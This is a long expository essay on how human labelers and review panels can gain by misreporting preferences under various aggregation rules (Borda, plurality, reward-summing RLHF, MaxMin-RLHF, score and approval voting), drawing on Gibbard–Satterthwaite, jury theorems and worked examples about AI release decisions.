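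Burying is also risky. On the nine-member panel, A's four supporters might try to bury B by reporting the order A, C, B. B's average win rate would fall from 0.67 to 0.44, but C's would rise from 0.39 to 0.61, so C, the option these four like least, would win. C would also win if only three of them did it. They can't make A win this way, because A's win rate stays at 0.44 and B's can't fall below that. The two labelers who buried X were safe because hardly anyone supported Z. A labeler who doesn't know how the others answer can't be sure that the third option has so little support.

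### Pretending to dislike what others like

Some newer methods estimate a separate reward function for each labeler and then combine the estimates. Kleine Buening and colleagues use two small examples to show that these methods are vulnerable to misreporting too. In both examples, a response has two features, and its worth to a labeler is the sum of the features, each multiplied by the weight the labeler gives it. The method has enough data to estimate the reported weights perfectly.

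Suppose the features are brevity and warmth. Ana cares only about brevity and Ben only about warmth, so their weights are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Response $a$ has features $(1/2,1/2)$, and response $b$ has $(3/4,0)$. A method that maximizes the sum of the two labelers' rewards chooses $a$, because $a$ is worth 1/2 to each, or 1 in total, while $b$ is worth 3/4 to Ana and nothing to Ben.

Ana can get $b$ by answering as if her weights were $(1,-1)$, which amounts to pretending that warmth annoys her. Response $a$ now appears to be worth nothing to her, so its reported total drops to 1/2. The reported total for $b$ is still 3/4, and the method chooses $b$. Ana's payoff rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and Ben's falls from 1/2 to 0. (The damage in this example is modest. The same paper has a worst case in which one labeler destroys nearly all the value.)

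The second example concerns MaxMin-RLHF, a method that chooses the response whose worth to the worst-off labeler is highest. Ana is the same as before, but the other labeler is now Carla, who gives each feature a weight of 1/2. Response $a$ is worth 1/2 to both of them, and response $b$ is worth 3/4 to Ana and 3/8 to Carla, so the method chooses $a$ when both report honestly. If Ana again claims weights of $(1,-1)$, $a$ appears to be worth nothing to her. She then looks like the worst-off labeler under $a$, and the method chooses $b$. The total worth rises from 1 to 9/8, but Carla drops from 1/2 to 3/8, even though the method is designed to make the worst-off labeler as well off as possible.

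In both examples Ana pretends to dislike something she doesn't mind, because the other labeler's favorite response has a lot of it. She doesn't have to exaggerate how much she likes brevity.

### What limits one labeler

Misreporting would be harder in practice than the examples suggest, partly because labelers don't choose which responses they compare. In the model of Kleine Buening and colleagues, each labeler receives a fixed set of pairs. The two labelers who buried X needed to see X next to Z. Two labelers may never see the same response, so a real labeler would have to bury a type of response, such as refusals or long answers, and rely on the reward model to generalize to responses it has not seen.

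Ana also can't write down her weights. She can only pick the better of two responses, and Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example of what this leaves out. Suppose response $a$ is worth 0 to everyone, while half of people support response $b$ and half oppose it. If $b$ is worth 3 to its supporters and −1 to its opponents, its average worth is 1. If it is worth 1 to its supporters and −3 to its opponents, its average worth is −1. The comparisons split evenly in both cases, so no method that uses only comparisons can always find the response with the higher average worth.

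Over many answers, however, a labeler can show how strongly she prefers a response by how consistently she picks it. In the Bradley–Terry model, an honest Ana picks $b$ over $a$ only about 56% of the time, because $b$ is worth just 1/4 more to her. With her pretended weights, the gap is 3/4 and she picks $b$ about 68% of the time. No single choice of $b$ would look odd, since it really is her favorite. Her pretense would be clearer in pairs that differ mainly in warmth, where she would keep choosing the colder response although she is indifferent.

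This is partly why Kleine Buening and colleagues don't define single answers flipped after the fact as misreports. A labeler who flipped them might only be correcting mistakes.

The last limit on a labeler's influence is their share of the data. If InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors had divided the work evenly, each would have supplied about 2.5% of the answers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* uses a dataset with 2,387 annotators, where an equal share would be about 0.04%. Real shares may be quite uneven, and a labeler who does a large part of the work on one topic could have much more influence on that topic. Labelers with similar views could also supply a large share together without coordinating.

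### When labelers always choose what they prefer

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (August 2026) proves that ordinary pooled training approaches a strategyproof rule as the noise in labelers' answers disappears. These examples seem at first to contradict that result.

The setting differs slightly from that of the Borda theorem. Users ask the trained model two-option questions, and it picks each option with its Bradley–Terry probability instead of always picking the one with the higher reward. The analysis measures the model's value to each person across all these questions, relative to a coin toss.

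As in the Borda proof, the fit has to get certain totals right. It follows that the pooled model is worth exactly as much to each person as a simple procedure would be, which is to draw one labeler at random for each question and copy that person's answer. If labelers answer without noise, this procedure gives each option a chance equal to its share of the votes. As in a majority vote between two options, nobody can then gain by misreporting. (If each labeler's share of the answers is the same on every question, this amounts to letting a randomly chosen labeler decide, a rule known as random dictatorship.)

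The result depends on several assumptions:

- What a response is worth to a person is a weighted sum of known features, as it was for Ana and Ben.
- The questions in training have the same mix as the questions users later ask.
- The fit has no penalty on large parameters. With a penalty, the outcome shifts by the size of the penalty times the fitted parameters.
- No labeler is exactly indifferent between the two options in any question.

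The second assumption is probably hard to meet, since users ask things that nobody thought of during training.

Labelers can again gain by misreporting when their answers are noisy. If they answer with Bradley–Terry noise and each has a fixed share of the answers, every labeler gains by answering as if all their preferences were stronger than they are. Exaggerating a little more always helps, so there is no best amount. Unlike burying or a compromise vote, exaggerating doesn't require knowing what anyone else will answer.

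But the gain can be tiny. If Ana supplies 2.5% of the answers and picks $b$ every time instead of 56% of the time, the pooled share for $b$ rises by about 1.1 percentage points. If the model follows that share exactly on this question, the change is worth about 0.003 to her. The formal definition counts this as misreporting because her answers overstate how much she cares, but whether it should is debatable. Ana does prefer $b$, so each answer taken alone is true, and an instructor might praise her consistency. Either way, always picking $b$ shifts influence from hesitant labelers to decisive ones.

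This route is unavailable in the noise-free limit because everyone is already as consistent as possible. Ana's trick also stops working. In a plain vote between $a$ and $b$, an honest Ana votes for $b$ and Ben votes for $a$. If she pretends to dislike warmth, she still votes for $b$, so nothing changes. The trick worked only because the earlier method estimated how strongly each labeler felt and added up the strengths. Ignoring strength lowers the total worth, though. The pooled model would choose each response half the time, for a total worth of 7/8, compared with 1 for honest reports under the earlier method.

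How close a real dataset comes to the limit depends on how noisy its labelers are. The paper bounds the distance between the pooled model's effect $\psi$ and the effect $\psi^*$ of the strategyproof rule:

$$\|\psi-\psi^*\|\le A\sum_n \lambda_n e^{-\eta m_n}$$

Here $\lambda_n$ is labeler $n$'s share of the answers, $\eta$ is the precision of labelers' answers, and $m_n$ is the smallest difference in worth labeler $n$ sees between the two options in any question users ask. $A$ is the average size of the difference between two options' features, and no two models can differ in effect by more than $A$.

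The bound shrinks quickly as $\eta m_n$ grows, but it depends on each labeler's closest comparison. If $\eta m_n$ is 5 for everyone, the distance is less than 1% of $A$, but this requires labelers to choose their preferred option more than 99% of the time even on the closest questions. If $\eta m_n$ is 0.25, like Ana's honest gap between $a$ and $b$, the bound is 78% of $A$ and rules out very little.

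InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If they all had the same preferences and disagreed only through noise, with the same error rate on every pair, each would have chosen the better response about 84% of the time. If they disagreed because they wanted different things, each may have been much more consistent. The agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell how much of the disagreement was noise, but asking the same labelers the same questions again would help.

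The burying example needs a separate explanation, because its five labelers answered without noise and two of them still gained by lying. It differs in how the developer uses the rewards. The response with the highest reward wins, so a small change in the order can change which one wins, whereas a model that picks options with Bradley–Terry probabilities has no single winner.

Suppose the two labelers who prefer Y value it at 1, X at 0.5 and Z at 0, and users ask the model to choose between each pair equally often. Burying X raises the model's chance of choosing Y over X from 40% to 58%. But it also lowers the chance of choosing Y over Z from near certainty to about 82%, and the chance of choosing X over Z from near certainty to about 78%. Over one question of each kind, burying X gives each of these labelers 0.50 more value than a model that chooses at random, but honest answers give them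 0.70 more, so they do better by answering honestly.

RLHF in practice probably falls between these two cases. Reinforcement learning pushes the model toward the responses with the highest predicted reward, as in the burying example, but developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which keeps it from always giving the top response. The more strongly a developer optimizes for reward, the more a labeler should be able to gain by burying a rival, even if every labeler answers with perfect consistency.

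## The view that no reporting format removes the incentive

Every counting method described so far rewards some false report. Plurality rule rewards compromise votes, the Borda count rewards burying, and the method that added up estimated rewards let Ana gain by pretending to dislike warmth. Some theorists think that, outside a few special cases, no format can avoid this weakness. Their claim rests on a proof, so it also covers methods that nobody has invented yet.

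### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson conjectured in 1961 that every serious voting system sometimes rewards strategic voting. Gibbard proved it in 1973, and Mark Satterthwaite, an economist, proved it independently in 1975. The theorem concerns rules that meet four conditions:

- The rule always returns exactly one winner.
- At least three options can win, each for some set of rankings.
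- Evaluators may submit any ranking of the options.
- Chance plays no part, so the same rankings always give the same winner.

Any such rule is either dictatorial, meaning it always chooses the favorite of one fixed evaluator, or open to manipulation (not strategyproof).

Barberà and Peleg found a proof that needs no algebra when there are two evaluators. Suppose Ruth and Sam submit rankings to a rule that meets the four conditions and that neither can manipulate. The proof leaves out any option that can never win and assumes that neither evaluator ranks two options equal. Once Ruth has submitted her ranking, Sam's menu is the set of options that can still win, depending on what he submits.

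1. *Sam always gets his favorite option on the menu.* If he got anything else, he could lie by submitting whichever ranking makes his favorite win.
2. *Ruth's first choice, X, is always on the menu.* X wins for some pair of rankings. If Sam submits his half of that pair, Ruth can get X by submitting hers, so her honest ranking must also get her X, or she would gain by lying. It follows that X wins whenever both of them rank it first.
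3. *The menu depends only on Ruth's first choice.* Suppose two rankings that both start with X gave Sam different menus, and only one menu included Z. If Sam ranks Z first and X second, Ruth gets Z from one of her rankings and X from the other. When the ranking that produces Z is her honest one, she gains by submitting the other.
4. *The menu contains either X alone or every option.* Suppose it contained X and Y but not Z. Let Ruth rank X first and Z second, and let Sam rank Z first and Y second. Y wins. If Ruth falsely ranked Z first, Z would win, and she prefers Z to Y.
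5. *The menu is of the same kind whatever Ruth ranks first.* Suppose Sam's menu were X alone when Ruth ranks X first, but every option when she ranks Y first. Let her honest order be Y, X, Z, and let Sam rank Z first. Z wins, although Ruth could have had X by ranking it first.

So either the menu always contains only Ruth's first choice, which makes Ruth a dictator, or it always contains every option, which makes Sam a dictator. Induction on the number of evaluators extends the result to larger groups. The last two steps need a third option, Z, so the proof fails when there are only two options.

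The theorem guarantees only that at least one set of honest rankings gives a member a reason to lie, and a particular panel may not have such rankings. If the nine members rank honestly and the panel gives 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place, B (release with limits) gets 12 points, A (release) gets 8 and C (withhold) gets 7. No single member can get a better result by lying, because members who prefer A or C to B already give that option 2 points, and each can take only one point away from B.

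But suppose one of B's three supporters comes to agree with A's four. The count becomes B 11, A 10, C 6, and B still wins. If one of A's five supporters then falsely ranks C above B, A and B tie at 10, and if two of them do it, A wins. One change of mind was enough to give A's supporters a reason to lie. An organizer has to choose the rule before knowing what the members think, so it helps little that a rule is safe for one set of opinions.

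### Grades and other formats

Asking evaluators for grades instead of rankings is not a general solution. Gibbard showed this in the same paper, where he derived the result about voting from a wider theorem about what he called game forms. A game form specifies what each person can do and which outcome follows from each combination of their actions, but not how much anyone likes the outcomes. The actions can be rankings, grades, comparisons or complete plans for what to say and do in a long meeting.

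Gibbard proved that if chance plays no part, at least three outcomes are possible, and nobody can force whichever outcome they like, then at least one participant has, for some preferences, no action that is best whatever the others do.

Approval voting, in which members back as many options as they like, is a simple example. It amounts to a graded score with only two grades, 0 and 1. Consider one of the two panel members who favor C. The other approves both C and B, while A's four supporters approve only A.

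| What B's three supporters approve | Approvals before the last member votes | If that member approves C alone | If that member approves C and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | A 4, B 4, C 1 | A and B tie | B wins |
| B and C | A 4, B 4, C 4 | C wins | B and C tie |

The member ranks C over B over A in both rows, and neither ballot puts a worse option above a better one. But approving B as well is the better choice in the first row and the worse choice in the second. So Gibbard's wider theorem implies that an evaluator's best report sometimes depends on what other people report, even if the evaluator is quite sure of their own opinions. It doesn't imply that evaluators must ever reverse a preference.

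With more grades, evaluators can also misreport in more obvious ways. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three evaluators who rate an AI response from 0 to 10, with the average as the final rating. One of them thinks the response deserves a 3 and expects the other two to each give it a 6. An honest 3 would make the average 5, but a 0 would make it 4, which is closer to the evaluator's real opinion.

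The theorem is harder to apply to training a language model, because a model's responses are usually partly random. Labelers' answers then determine the probability of each response instead of a single winner. This is how pooled training can approach a strategyproof rule when labelers answer without noise. The theorem applies directly if a developer uses the same feedback to choose, without randomness, one of three candidate models for release.

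People who accept the theorem still disagree about how much it matters. According to *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, Dowding and Hees argued in 2008 that democrats shouldn't worry about manipulation. The chapter treats manipulation as a more serious problem, partly because well-informed voters can cast more effective votes than others. It adds that even if everyone manipulated equally well, they would all waste effort working out how to vote.

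### Decisions between two options

The theorem does not apply to majority voting between two options, or to a rule that requires two thirds of the votes for one of them. Majority voting is the only rule for two options that treats voters alike, treats the options alike and breaks a tie when one option gains support. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* attributes this result to May.

Limiting the final vote to two options only moves the incentive to misreport to the drafting of the question, because somebody has to choose those options. On the nine-member panel, B would beat either rival in a final vote, but C would beat A. A chair who favors C therefore has a good reason to call B impractical and take it off the list. If the members choose which option to drop, the whole procedure again has three possible winners, and the theorem applies to it.

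Labelers' pairwise comparisons don't count as separate two-option votes, because the fit combines them on one scale.

### Reviewers who share a goal

Limiting a choice to two options does not always make people report honestly what they know. Members of an expert panel may all want the same thing but hold different evidence about which option will achieve it. The Condorcet jury theorem holds that a majority is more likely than a single person to find the better of two options, and most proofs of it had assumed that people vote as their own evidence suggests. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, found that such voting is not an equilibrium in their model. If everyone else votes that way, someone can do better by not doing so, even though all the voters share a goal.

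Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, applied the idea to juries that need a unanimous verdict to convict. The same reasoning works for three reviewers deciding whether to release an AI system, if release requires all three votes. Suppose the system is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and each reviewer runs a private test that gives the right answer 70% of the time. All three think releasing an unsafe system is as bad as blocking a safe one.

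Consider a reviewer whose own test indicates that the system is unsafe. If either of the others votes against release, this reviewer's vote changes nothing. It matters only if both vote for release, and if they vote as their tests suggest, both of their tests must have indicated that the system is safe. Given two favorable tests and one unfavorable one, the chance that the system is safe is

$$\frac{0.7^2\times 0.3}{0.7^2\times 0.3+0.3^2\times 0.7}=0.7.$$

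The reviewer should therefore vote for release, against their own test. But if all three always did this, their votes would carry no information about the tests, and each would do better to follow their own. In the equilibrium where all three use the same strategy, a reviewer with an unfavorable test votes for release about 31% of the time. At that rate, the two votes are equally good. With six reviewers, the rate is about 65%.

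| Rule and behavior | Chance of releasing a safe system | Chance of releasing an unsafe system |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, three reviewers who follow their tests | 34% | 3% |
| Unanimity, three strategic reviewers | 50% | 14% |
| Unanimity, six strategic reviewers | 52% | 19% |
| Majority, three reviewers who follow their tests | 78% | 22% |

When an organizer requires unanimity to keep unsafe systems from being released, reviewers who vote strategically release an unsafe system about five times as often as they would by following their tests. Doubling the number of reviewers makes such a release more likely. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found the same pattern in their jury model, where a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent defendant. Under majority rule, a reviewer's vote matters only when the other two disagree. The other two reviewers' tests then cancel out, so the reviewer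 does best to follow their own test.

Averaged over safe and unsafe systems, three strategic reviewers make the wrong decision 32% of the time under unanimity, compared with 34% for three who vote according to their tests. The strategic reviewers are partly correcting for a rule that, by the reviewers' own standards, blocks too many safe systems. But anyone who reads a unanimous vote as three favorable tests will be more confident than the evidence justifies.

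*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested the theory on groups of three and six people, under majority and unanimity rules, with and without discussion before the vote. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction when their private information pointed to innocence. Individual votes fitted the theory fairly well, but the groups' decisions differed from its predictions.

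Participants in jury-voting experiments can often calculate the odds, but real panel members usually can't. In *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, Li and Suzuki (2015) therefore gave participants no probabilities for their evidence, and they still found strategic voting. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* also found strategic voting with larger juries and a stricter standard of doubt, though generally less than Feddersen and Pesendorfer predict.

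Discussion can solve the problem when members share a goal. If the three reviewers announce their test results before voting, none of them has a reason to lie, because all three want the same decision once they know the results. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds communication, or the possibility of a mistrial, to the jury model and finds general conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium. When jurors vote sincerely under those conditions, unanimity leads to fewer errors than any other voting rule. Discussion is much less reliable on the nine-member panel, where members want different outcomes and may mislead one another about how they will vote.

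### Panels that return a shortlist

A panel that only advises a minister or a board could return several options instead of one. Whether a member gains from changing this shortlist depends on what they expect to happen to it afterward. The Duggan–Schwartz theorem covers optimists, who judge a list by its best option, and pessimists, who judge it by its worst.

Duggan and Schwartz's theorem covers rules that turn rankings of three or more options into a list of one or more of them, without using chance. The rule must treat all members alike, and each option must be able to appear on the list alone for some set of rankings. Any such rule either always lists every member's first choice or sometimes allows an optimist or a pessimist to gain by misreporting.

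Suppose the nine-member panel lists every option that at least three members rank first. If one of B's supporters has again joined A's, five members rank A first, two B and two C, so only A makes the list. Either of C's supporters can get B onto the list by falsely ranking it first. An optimist will do this as a compromise on the board's eventual choice, hoping that the board then chooses B.

The panel could avoid the problem by listing every member's first choice, but the list would still contain all three options because each is somebody's favorite.

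*Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* notes that some rules that return lists are strategyproof under other assumptions about how people compare lists. These results are of limited use when someone must eventually choose one option. If the panel also fixes how to pick from the list, for example by taking the first option alphabetically, the two stages together form a single-winner rule, and the original theorem applies again. Returning a list removes the incentive to misreport only if the last stage is left unspecified and members respond to that uncertainty as the results assume.

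(The theorem's two remaining conditions can fail as well. If everyone's preferences follow one common scale, choosing the median favorite is strategyproof, and if chance is allowed, so is letting a randomly drawn member decide.)

### Whether misreports are too hard to find

In 1989 Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick accepted the theorem but argued that a rule open to manipulation in principle could still be safe in practice if finding the right lie took more computation than evaluators could carry out. They considered a voter who knows the rule and everyone else's ballots and wants to know whether any ballot of their own would make a given option win.

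For many rules, including the Borda count, a simple method finds a ballot that makes a voter's desired option win, if such a ballot exists. The voter ranks that option first, then fills each following place with any option that can go there without making the desired option lose. If no option fits, no ballot works. But Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick found a rule for which the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a manageable time as the number of options grows. Bartholdi and Orlin later proved the same for the instant runoff, which repeatedly drops the option with the fewest first places. Under the Borda count, the problem becomes NP-hard when two voters work together.

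The difficulty of finding a successful misreport protects a small panel very little, because it depends on having many options. Three options allow only six rankings, so a member can try them all, and two members acting together have only 21 combinations to try. If votes have different weights, a large group of manipulators can face a hard problem even with three options, because they may have to divide their weights almost exactly evenly between two rivals. But *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* describes experiments in which Walsh found this problem easy to solve except in rather artificial, closely balanced elections.

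NP-hardness also describes only the worst cases. Walsh could often compute successful manipulations of the instant runoff quickly, even with hundreds of options. Mossel and Rácz (2012) proved that if voters' rankings are random, the chance that someone can gain by misreporting can fall no faster than polynomially as the numbers of voters and options grow. Their result covers all rules with three or more options that differ substantially from every strategyproof rule. That chance could still be small. Real preferences, unlike random rankings, tend to follow patterns, such as a common left-to-right order, that often make manipulation easier to compute.

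Size may protect a large electorate from manipulation better than computational difficulty does. Xia and Conitzer found that, for a very broad class of voting rules and under some assumptions about how votes are distributed, the threshold is roughly the square root of the number of voters. Much smaller groups can hardly ever change the result, while much larger ones nearly always can. With 10,000 labelers, the square root is 100, so one dishonest labeler would seldom change the result, but a few hundred with the same aim might.

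### Whether evaluators know too little

Another reply is that evaluators rarely know enough about each other to misreport successfully. Conitzer and colleagues accept that the incentive may be weaker when people don't know how others will vote or which voting rule will be used. But they point out that an organizer often can't guarantee such ignorance, and they compare relying on it to protecting a computer by keeping its design secret. Panel members usually learn a good deal about one another by talking, and the InstructGPT team published the formula it used to fit its reward model.

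Evaluators may also need to know very little about the other votes to misreport safely. Suppose one of C's two supporters on the nine-member panel is sure that none of the other seven will vote for C, but has no idea how those seven will divide between A and B. C can't win under the plurality rule, so voting for B never gives this member a worse result than voting for C, and it gives a better one whenever the race between A and B is close.

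An organizer could also settle for a rule that makes honesty the best policy on average, given what members believe about one another. This is weaker than strategyproofness, which makes honesty best whatever others report. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* describes the revelation principle. Roughly, if a procedure has a good equilibrium, another procedure can produce the same outcomes by asking people for their preferences and then voting strategically on their behalf. Members then do best on average by reporting honestly. But the organizer needs to know what members believe about each other, and a member who learns how colleagues actually reported may still gain by lying.

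Keeping labelers ignorant of one another also does nothing to discourage them from exaggerating the strength of their preferences. When answers are noisy and the model is trained on all the labelers' pooled answers, exaggerating benefits a labeler whatever the others do.

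## The view that evaluators should score every option and the scores be added

Even if every reporting format rewards some misreport, an organizer may prefer one kind of misreport to another. Under the plurality rule, the two panel members who favor C (withhold) have to abandon it to help B (release with limits). Advocates of scoring want a ballot on which nobody has to abandon a favorite to help another option. Steven Brams and Peter Fishburn argued in 1978 for approval voting, in which each voter either approves or doesn't approve each option. Score voting replaces these two grades with a finer scale, such as 0 to 10, and the option with the highest total wins.

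### Why the favorite is safe

On a score ballot, an evaluator can raise one option's score without lowering another's. If an evaluator raises the score of their favorite, F, to the maximum and all other scores stay the same, F's total goes up and no other total changes. Either the winner stays the same or F wins, and in a tie F's chances can only improve, so the evaluator never ends up worse off.

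By the same reasoning, giving the least-liked option a 0 never hurts the evaluator. Lowering its score reduces its total and leaves the others unchanged, so the only possible effect on the outcome is that it stops winning. With three options, the evaluator then has only the middle option's score to decide, and no choice of that score puts a worse option above a better one on the ballot.

This freedom is especially useful when two options are nearly the same. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a group choosing a restaurant, in which 52% prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. Someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, and its supporters split evenly between them. Under the plurality rule, the Indian restaurant wins with 48%, unless those supporters agree on a floor. With approval ballots, they can approve both floors, and each floor gets 52%. A chatbot may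 well produce several nearly identical responses to a prompt, so this problem could be common when people choose among them.

Approval ballots can also help a divided majority that cannot coordinate in advance. *One Person Many Votes* proves that, in its model of a large election, approval voting has a single equilibrium, and its outcome is the one voters would reach if they could share their information and coordinate. Plurality rule and two-round elections lack this property. The result still holds when some voters have directly opposed preferences, as long as there are not too many of them.

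### Exaggeration on the nine-member panel

If the nine members score the options honestly, A (release) gets 40 points, B gets 62 and C gets 35, so B wins. A's four supporters each gave B 6 points. If all four lower that score to 0, B drops to 38 and A wins with 40. All four have to do this, because if only three do, B still wins 44 to 40.

The other five members can respond. If C's two supporters raise their scores for B from 4 to 10, while still giving C their top score, B wins with 50 points. B would also win, with 44 points, if only one of them did this. But B's supporters can also raise their scores for C, so the result depends on what both groups do. In every row below, A's supporters give 10 points to A and none to B or C.

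| Score B's supporters give C | Score C's supporters give B | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (honest) | 4 (honest) | 40 | 38 | 35 | A |
| 5 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 35 | B |
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 38 | 50 | C |
| 10 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 50 | B and C tie |
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 30 | 20 | A |

Under the plurality rule, A won when both groups switched to their second choice, because they had only swapped options. When scores are added, both groups can raise the score of their second choice and A still loses, which is an advantage for members who can't coordinate.

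A standoff is still possible because B's supporters and C's supporters would each like the other group to make the concession alone. Each group therefore has a reason to keep the score of the other's option low, and if both do, A wins. A's supporters also take a risk when they cut B to 0, since C wins if only B's supporters respond.

### Why the best scores are usually the extremes

A's supporters cut B's score to 0, and C's supporters raised it to 10. In a large group, a strategic evaluator would usually give every option either 0 or 10.

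Let $p_{XY}$ be the chance that one extra point for X changes the winner from Y to X, and let $u_X$ be what X is worth to the evaluator. The expected gain from giving X one more point is

$$g_X=\sum_{Y\neq X}p_{XY}\,(u_X-u_Y).$$

In a large group, ten points from one evaluator are small compared with the uncertainty about the margin, so the tenth point is about as likely to decide the result as the first. If $g_X$ is positive, all ten points are therefore worth giving, and the evaluator should give X a 10. If $g_X$ is negative, every point does harm on average, and the evaluator should give X a 0. A middle score is as good as an extreme one only if $g_X$ is exactly zero.

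Put differently, X should get a 10 if it is worth more than the average of its rivals, with each rival weighted by how likely it is to be in a close race with X. The favorite always passes this test and the least-liked option always fails it.

For a member who grades C at 10, B at 4 and A at 0, the best score to give B depends on which pairs of options are likely to be in a close race. Suppose the chances of a close race are in the same proportions as in the plurality example, with 0.10 for A and B, 0.02 for A and C, and 0.01 for B and C. Then $g_B = 0.10\times 4 - 0.01\times 6 = 0.34$, and the member should give B a 10. If the chances for A and B and for B and C were swapped, $g_B$ would be $0.01\times 4-0.10\times 6=-0.56$, and the member should give B a 0.

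With the original chances, the member should give B a 10 if it is worth more than about 0.9 to them. Under the plurality rule, the member should vote for B only if it is worth more than about 3.3, because voting for B means giving up a vote for C. Scoring therefore makes it easier to support a second choice, but it also gives the member a reason to report that an option worth 1 is worth 10.

*Preference intensity representation* (Nuñez and Laslier, 2014) proves a general version of this result for rules that add up points, using Myerson and Weber's model of large elections. The paper defines a ballot as extremal if it can't be written as a mixture of other available ballots and doesn't amount to abstaining. A ballot of 10, 6 and 0 isn't extremal, because it has the same average effect as casting 10, 10, 0 with 60% probability and 10, 0, 0 with 40% probability. Two rules with the same extremal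 ballots, apart from scale, have the same equilibrium outcomes. The extremal ballots in score voting contain only 0s and 10s, so they are approval ballots multiplied by ten. In a large election with strategic voters, score voting should therefore produce the same outcomes as approval voting.

The argument for extreme scores has several conditions:

- The rule adds or averages the scores, and evaluators can score each option independently.
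- The evaluator cares only about which option wins.
- Each extra point is about equally likely to decide the result.
- Ties among three or more options are rare enough to ignore.

With four or more options, even these conditions don't guarantee an honest order. Suppose four options are worth 9, 6, 4 and 1 to an evaluator, who expects a close race either between the first two or between the last two. The evaluator should give the option worth 6 a 0, because it mostly competes with a better one, and the option worth 4 a 10, because it mostly competes with a worse one. This reverses their true order. Such a pattern of close races is unusual, but it shows that an evaluator can have reason to misorder the middle options even when giving the favorite the top score is safe.

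### When a middle score is better

On a small panel, evaluators may know the totals so well that giving an option one point achieves everything they want, and the other nine points add only risk. In the discussion of Gibbard's theorem, one of C's supporters had to decide whether to approve B on an approval ballot. Approving B was better if B's supporters approved only B, but worse if they also approved C.

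If each approval on the same ballots counts as 10 points, then before this member votes, A and B have 40 points each and C has either 10 or 40. The member gives C a 10, which brings it to 20 or 50. If the member also gives B a 4, B has 44, which beats A's 40 in the first case and loses to C's 50 in the second. Any whole score for B from 1 to 9 gets the member the best available result in both cases, whereas a 0 leaves A and B tied in the first case and a 10 leaves B and C tied in the second. The honest grade of 4 is therefore one of the best reports, and the member can give it without guessing how the others voted.

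Nuñez and Laslier (2010), in *Overstating*, likewise found that voters in a small electorate don't need to exaggerate. They also found that adding more grades hardly changes which options can win in such an electorate. In the example, the middle score spares the member a difficult choice, but B and C could each also have won with approval ballots.

A middle score can also be best for evaluators who care about the final rating. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, an evaluator thinks a response deserves a 3 while two others each give it a 6, so the evaluator reports a 0 to pull the average from 5 down to 4. If this evaluator thought the response deserved a 4.5, the best report would be 1.5, which brings the average to 4.5, because a 0 would still lower it to 4.

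Exaggerating works for the first evaluator only as long as the other two don't notice or don't mind. If they each respond by raising their score from 6 to 9, the average rises to 6, and the first evaluator, already at 0, can't go any lower. The rating is now further from 3 than it was when everyone was honest. If the rating had been the median of the scores, it would have been 6 under honest scoring, and none of the three could have moved it closer to their own view by misreporting.

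### Mild scores against extreme ones

An evaluator who reports small differences honestly uses only a small part of the scale. *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?* (Darlington, 2018) gives an example with 99 voters, two options and a scale from 0 to 100. Ninety-eight voters score A one point above B. The last voter gives A 0 and B 100. B wins by two points, although 98 of the 99 voters prefer A.

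This result is defensible if the last voter is honest, because B may matter enormously to that person while the others barely care. Adding scores is attractive because it can protect people in that position, such as the low-income students who needed to hear about the Pell Grant. But the organizer can't tell an honest voter from one who slightly prefers B and exaggerates, since both would submit the same ballot.

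With two options, majority voting is strategyproof, but score voting isn't. Darlington, who opposes score voting and prefers a rule based on head-to-head majorities, tested how much this could matter in a simulated election. He placed 999 voters along a line, most of them near the middle. Candidate A stood at the center and candidate B slightly to one side, so 551 voters were closer to A and 448 to B. Each voter's honest rating of a candidate was 10 minus the distance between them. With honest ratings, A won comfortably. Darlington then had B's supporters switch, starting with those furthest from the center, to giving B the highest rating in use and A the lowest. B won after only nine of them had switched.

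So few exaggerators were enough because the candidates were similar. No honest voter rated them more than about 0.26 points apart, while an exaggerator could score them more than 3 points apart. If all 999 voters had scored honestly, A would have led by roughly 26 points in total, and each exaggerator cut that lead by about 3.

Both examples assume that the other side stays honest. In the 99-voter case, A would win again if one of the 98 raised the gap between A and B from one point to four. In the simulation, A would win by 551 to 448 if everyone used the extremes. Darlington expects voters to learn to exaggerate after losing an election or two, so that two-candidate score elections end up as majority votes and voters become more cynical.

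When only some evaluators exaggerate, the losers are those who report moderate views honestly, perhaps because they are scrupulous or were not told how the scores would be used. On the nine-member panel, if A's supporters exaggerate and nobody responds, A wins instead of B. A's supporters gain 4 points each, but B's three supporters lose 10 each and C's two supporters lose 4 each. The members' true grades for the winning option then add up to 40, down from 62.

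When everyone exaggerates, a different group can lose. Suppose 80 customers would slightly prefer an admissions assistant that leaves out the Pell Grant, by one point on a ten-point scale, and 20 would much prefer one that mentions it, by nine points. With honest scores, mentioning it wins by 180 to 80. If all 100 customers use the extremes, leaving it out wins by 800 to 200. The students who need the grant can gain almost nothing by exaggerating, since their honest scores were already near the ends of the scale, and they lose the protection the scores were supposed to give them.

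### Rescaling and coarser scales

An organizer could try to equalize influence by stretching each evaluator's scores so that the highest becomes 10 and the lowest becomes 0. In the 99-voter example, this turns every ballot into a full vote for one option, and A wins by 98 votes to 1. Stretching also helps when some evaluators grade more harshly than others. But with two options, adding stretched scores is the same as taking a majority vote, so the students in the admissions example lose again even if everyone is honest.

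Stretching scores to fill the whole scale changes nothing on the nine-member panel, because every member already gives one option a 10 and another a 0. A's supporters can still lower their score for B from 6 to 0.

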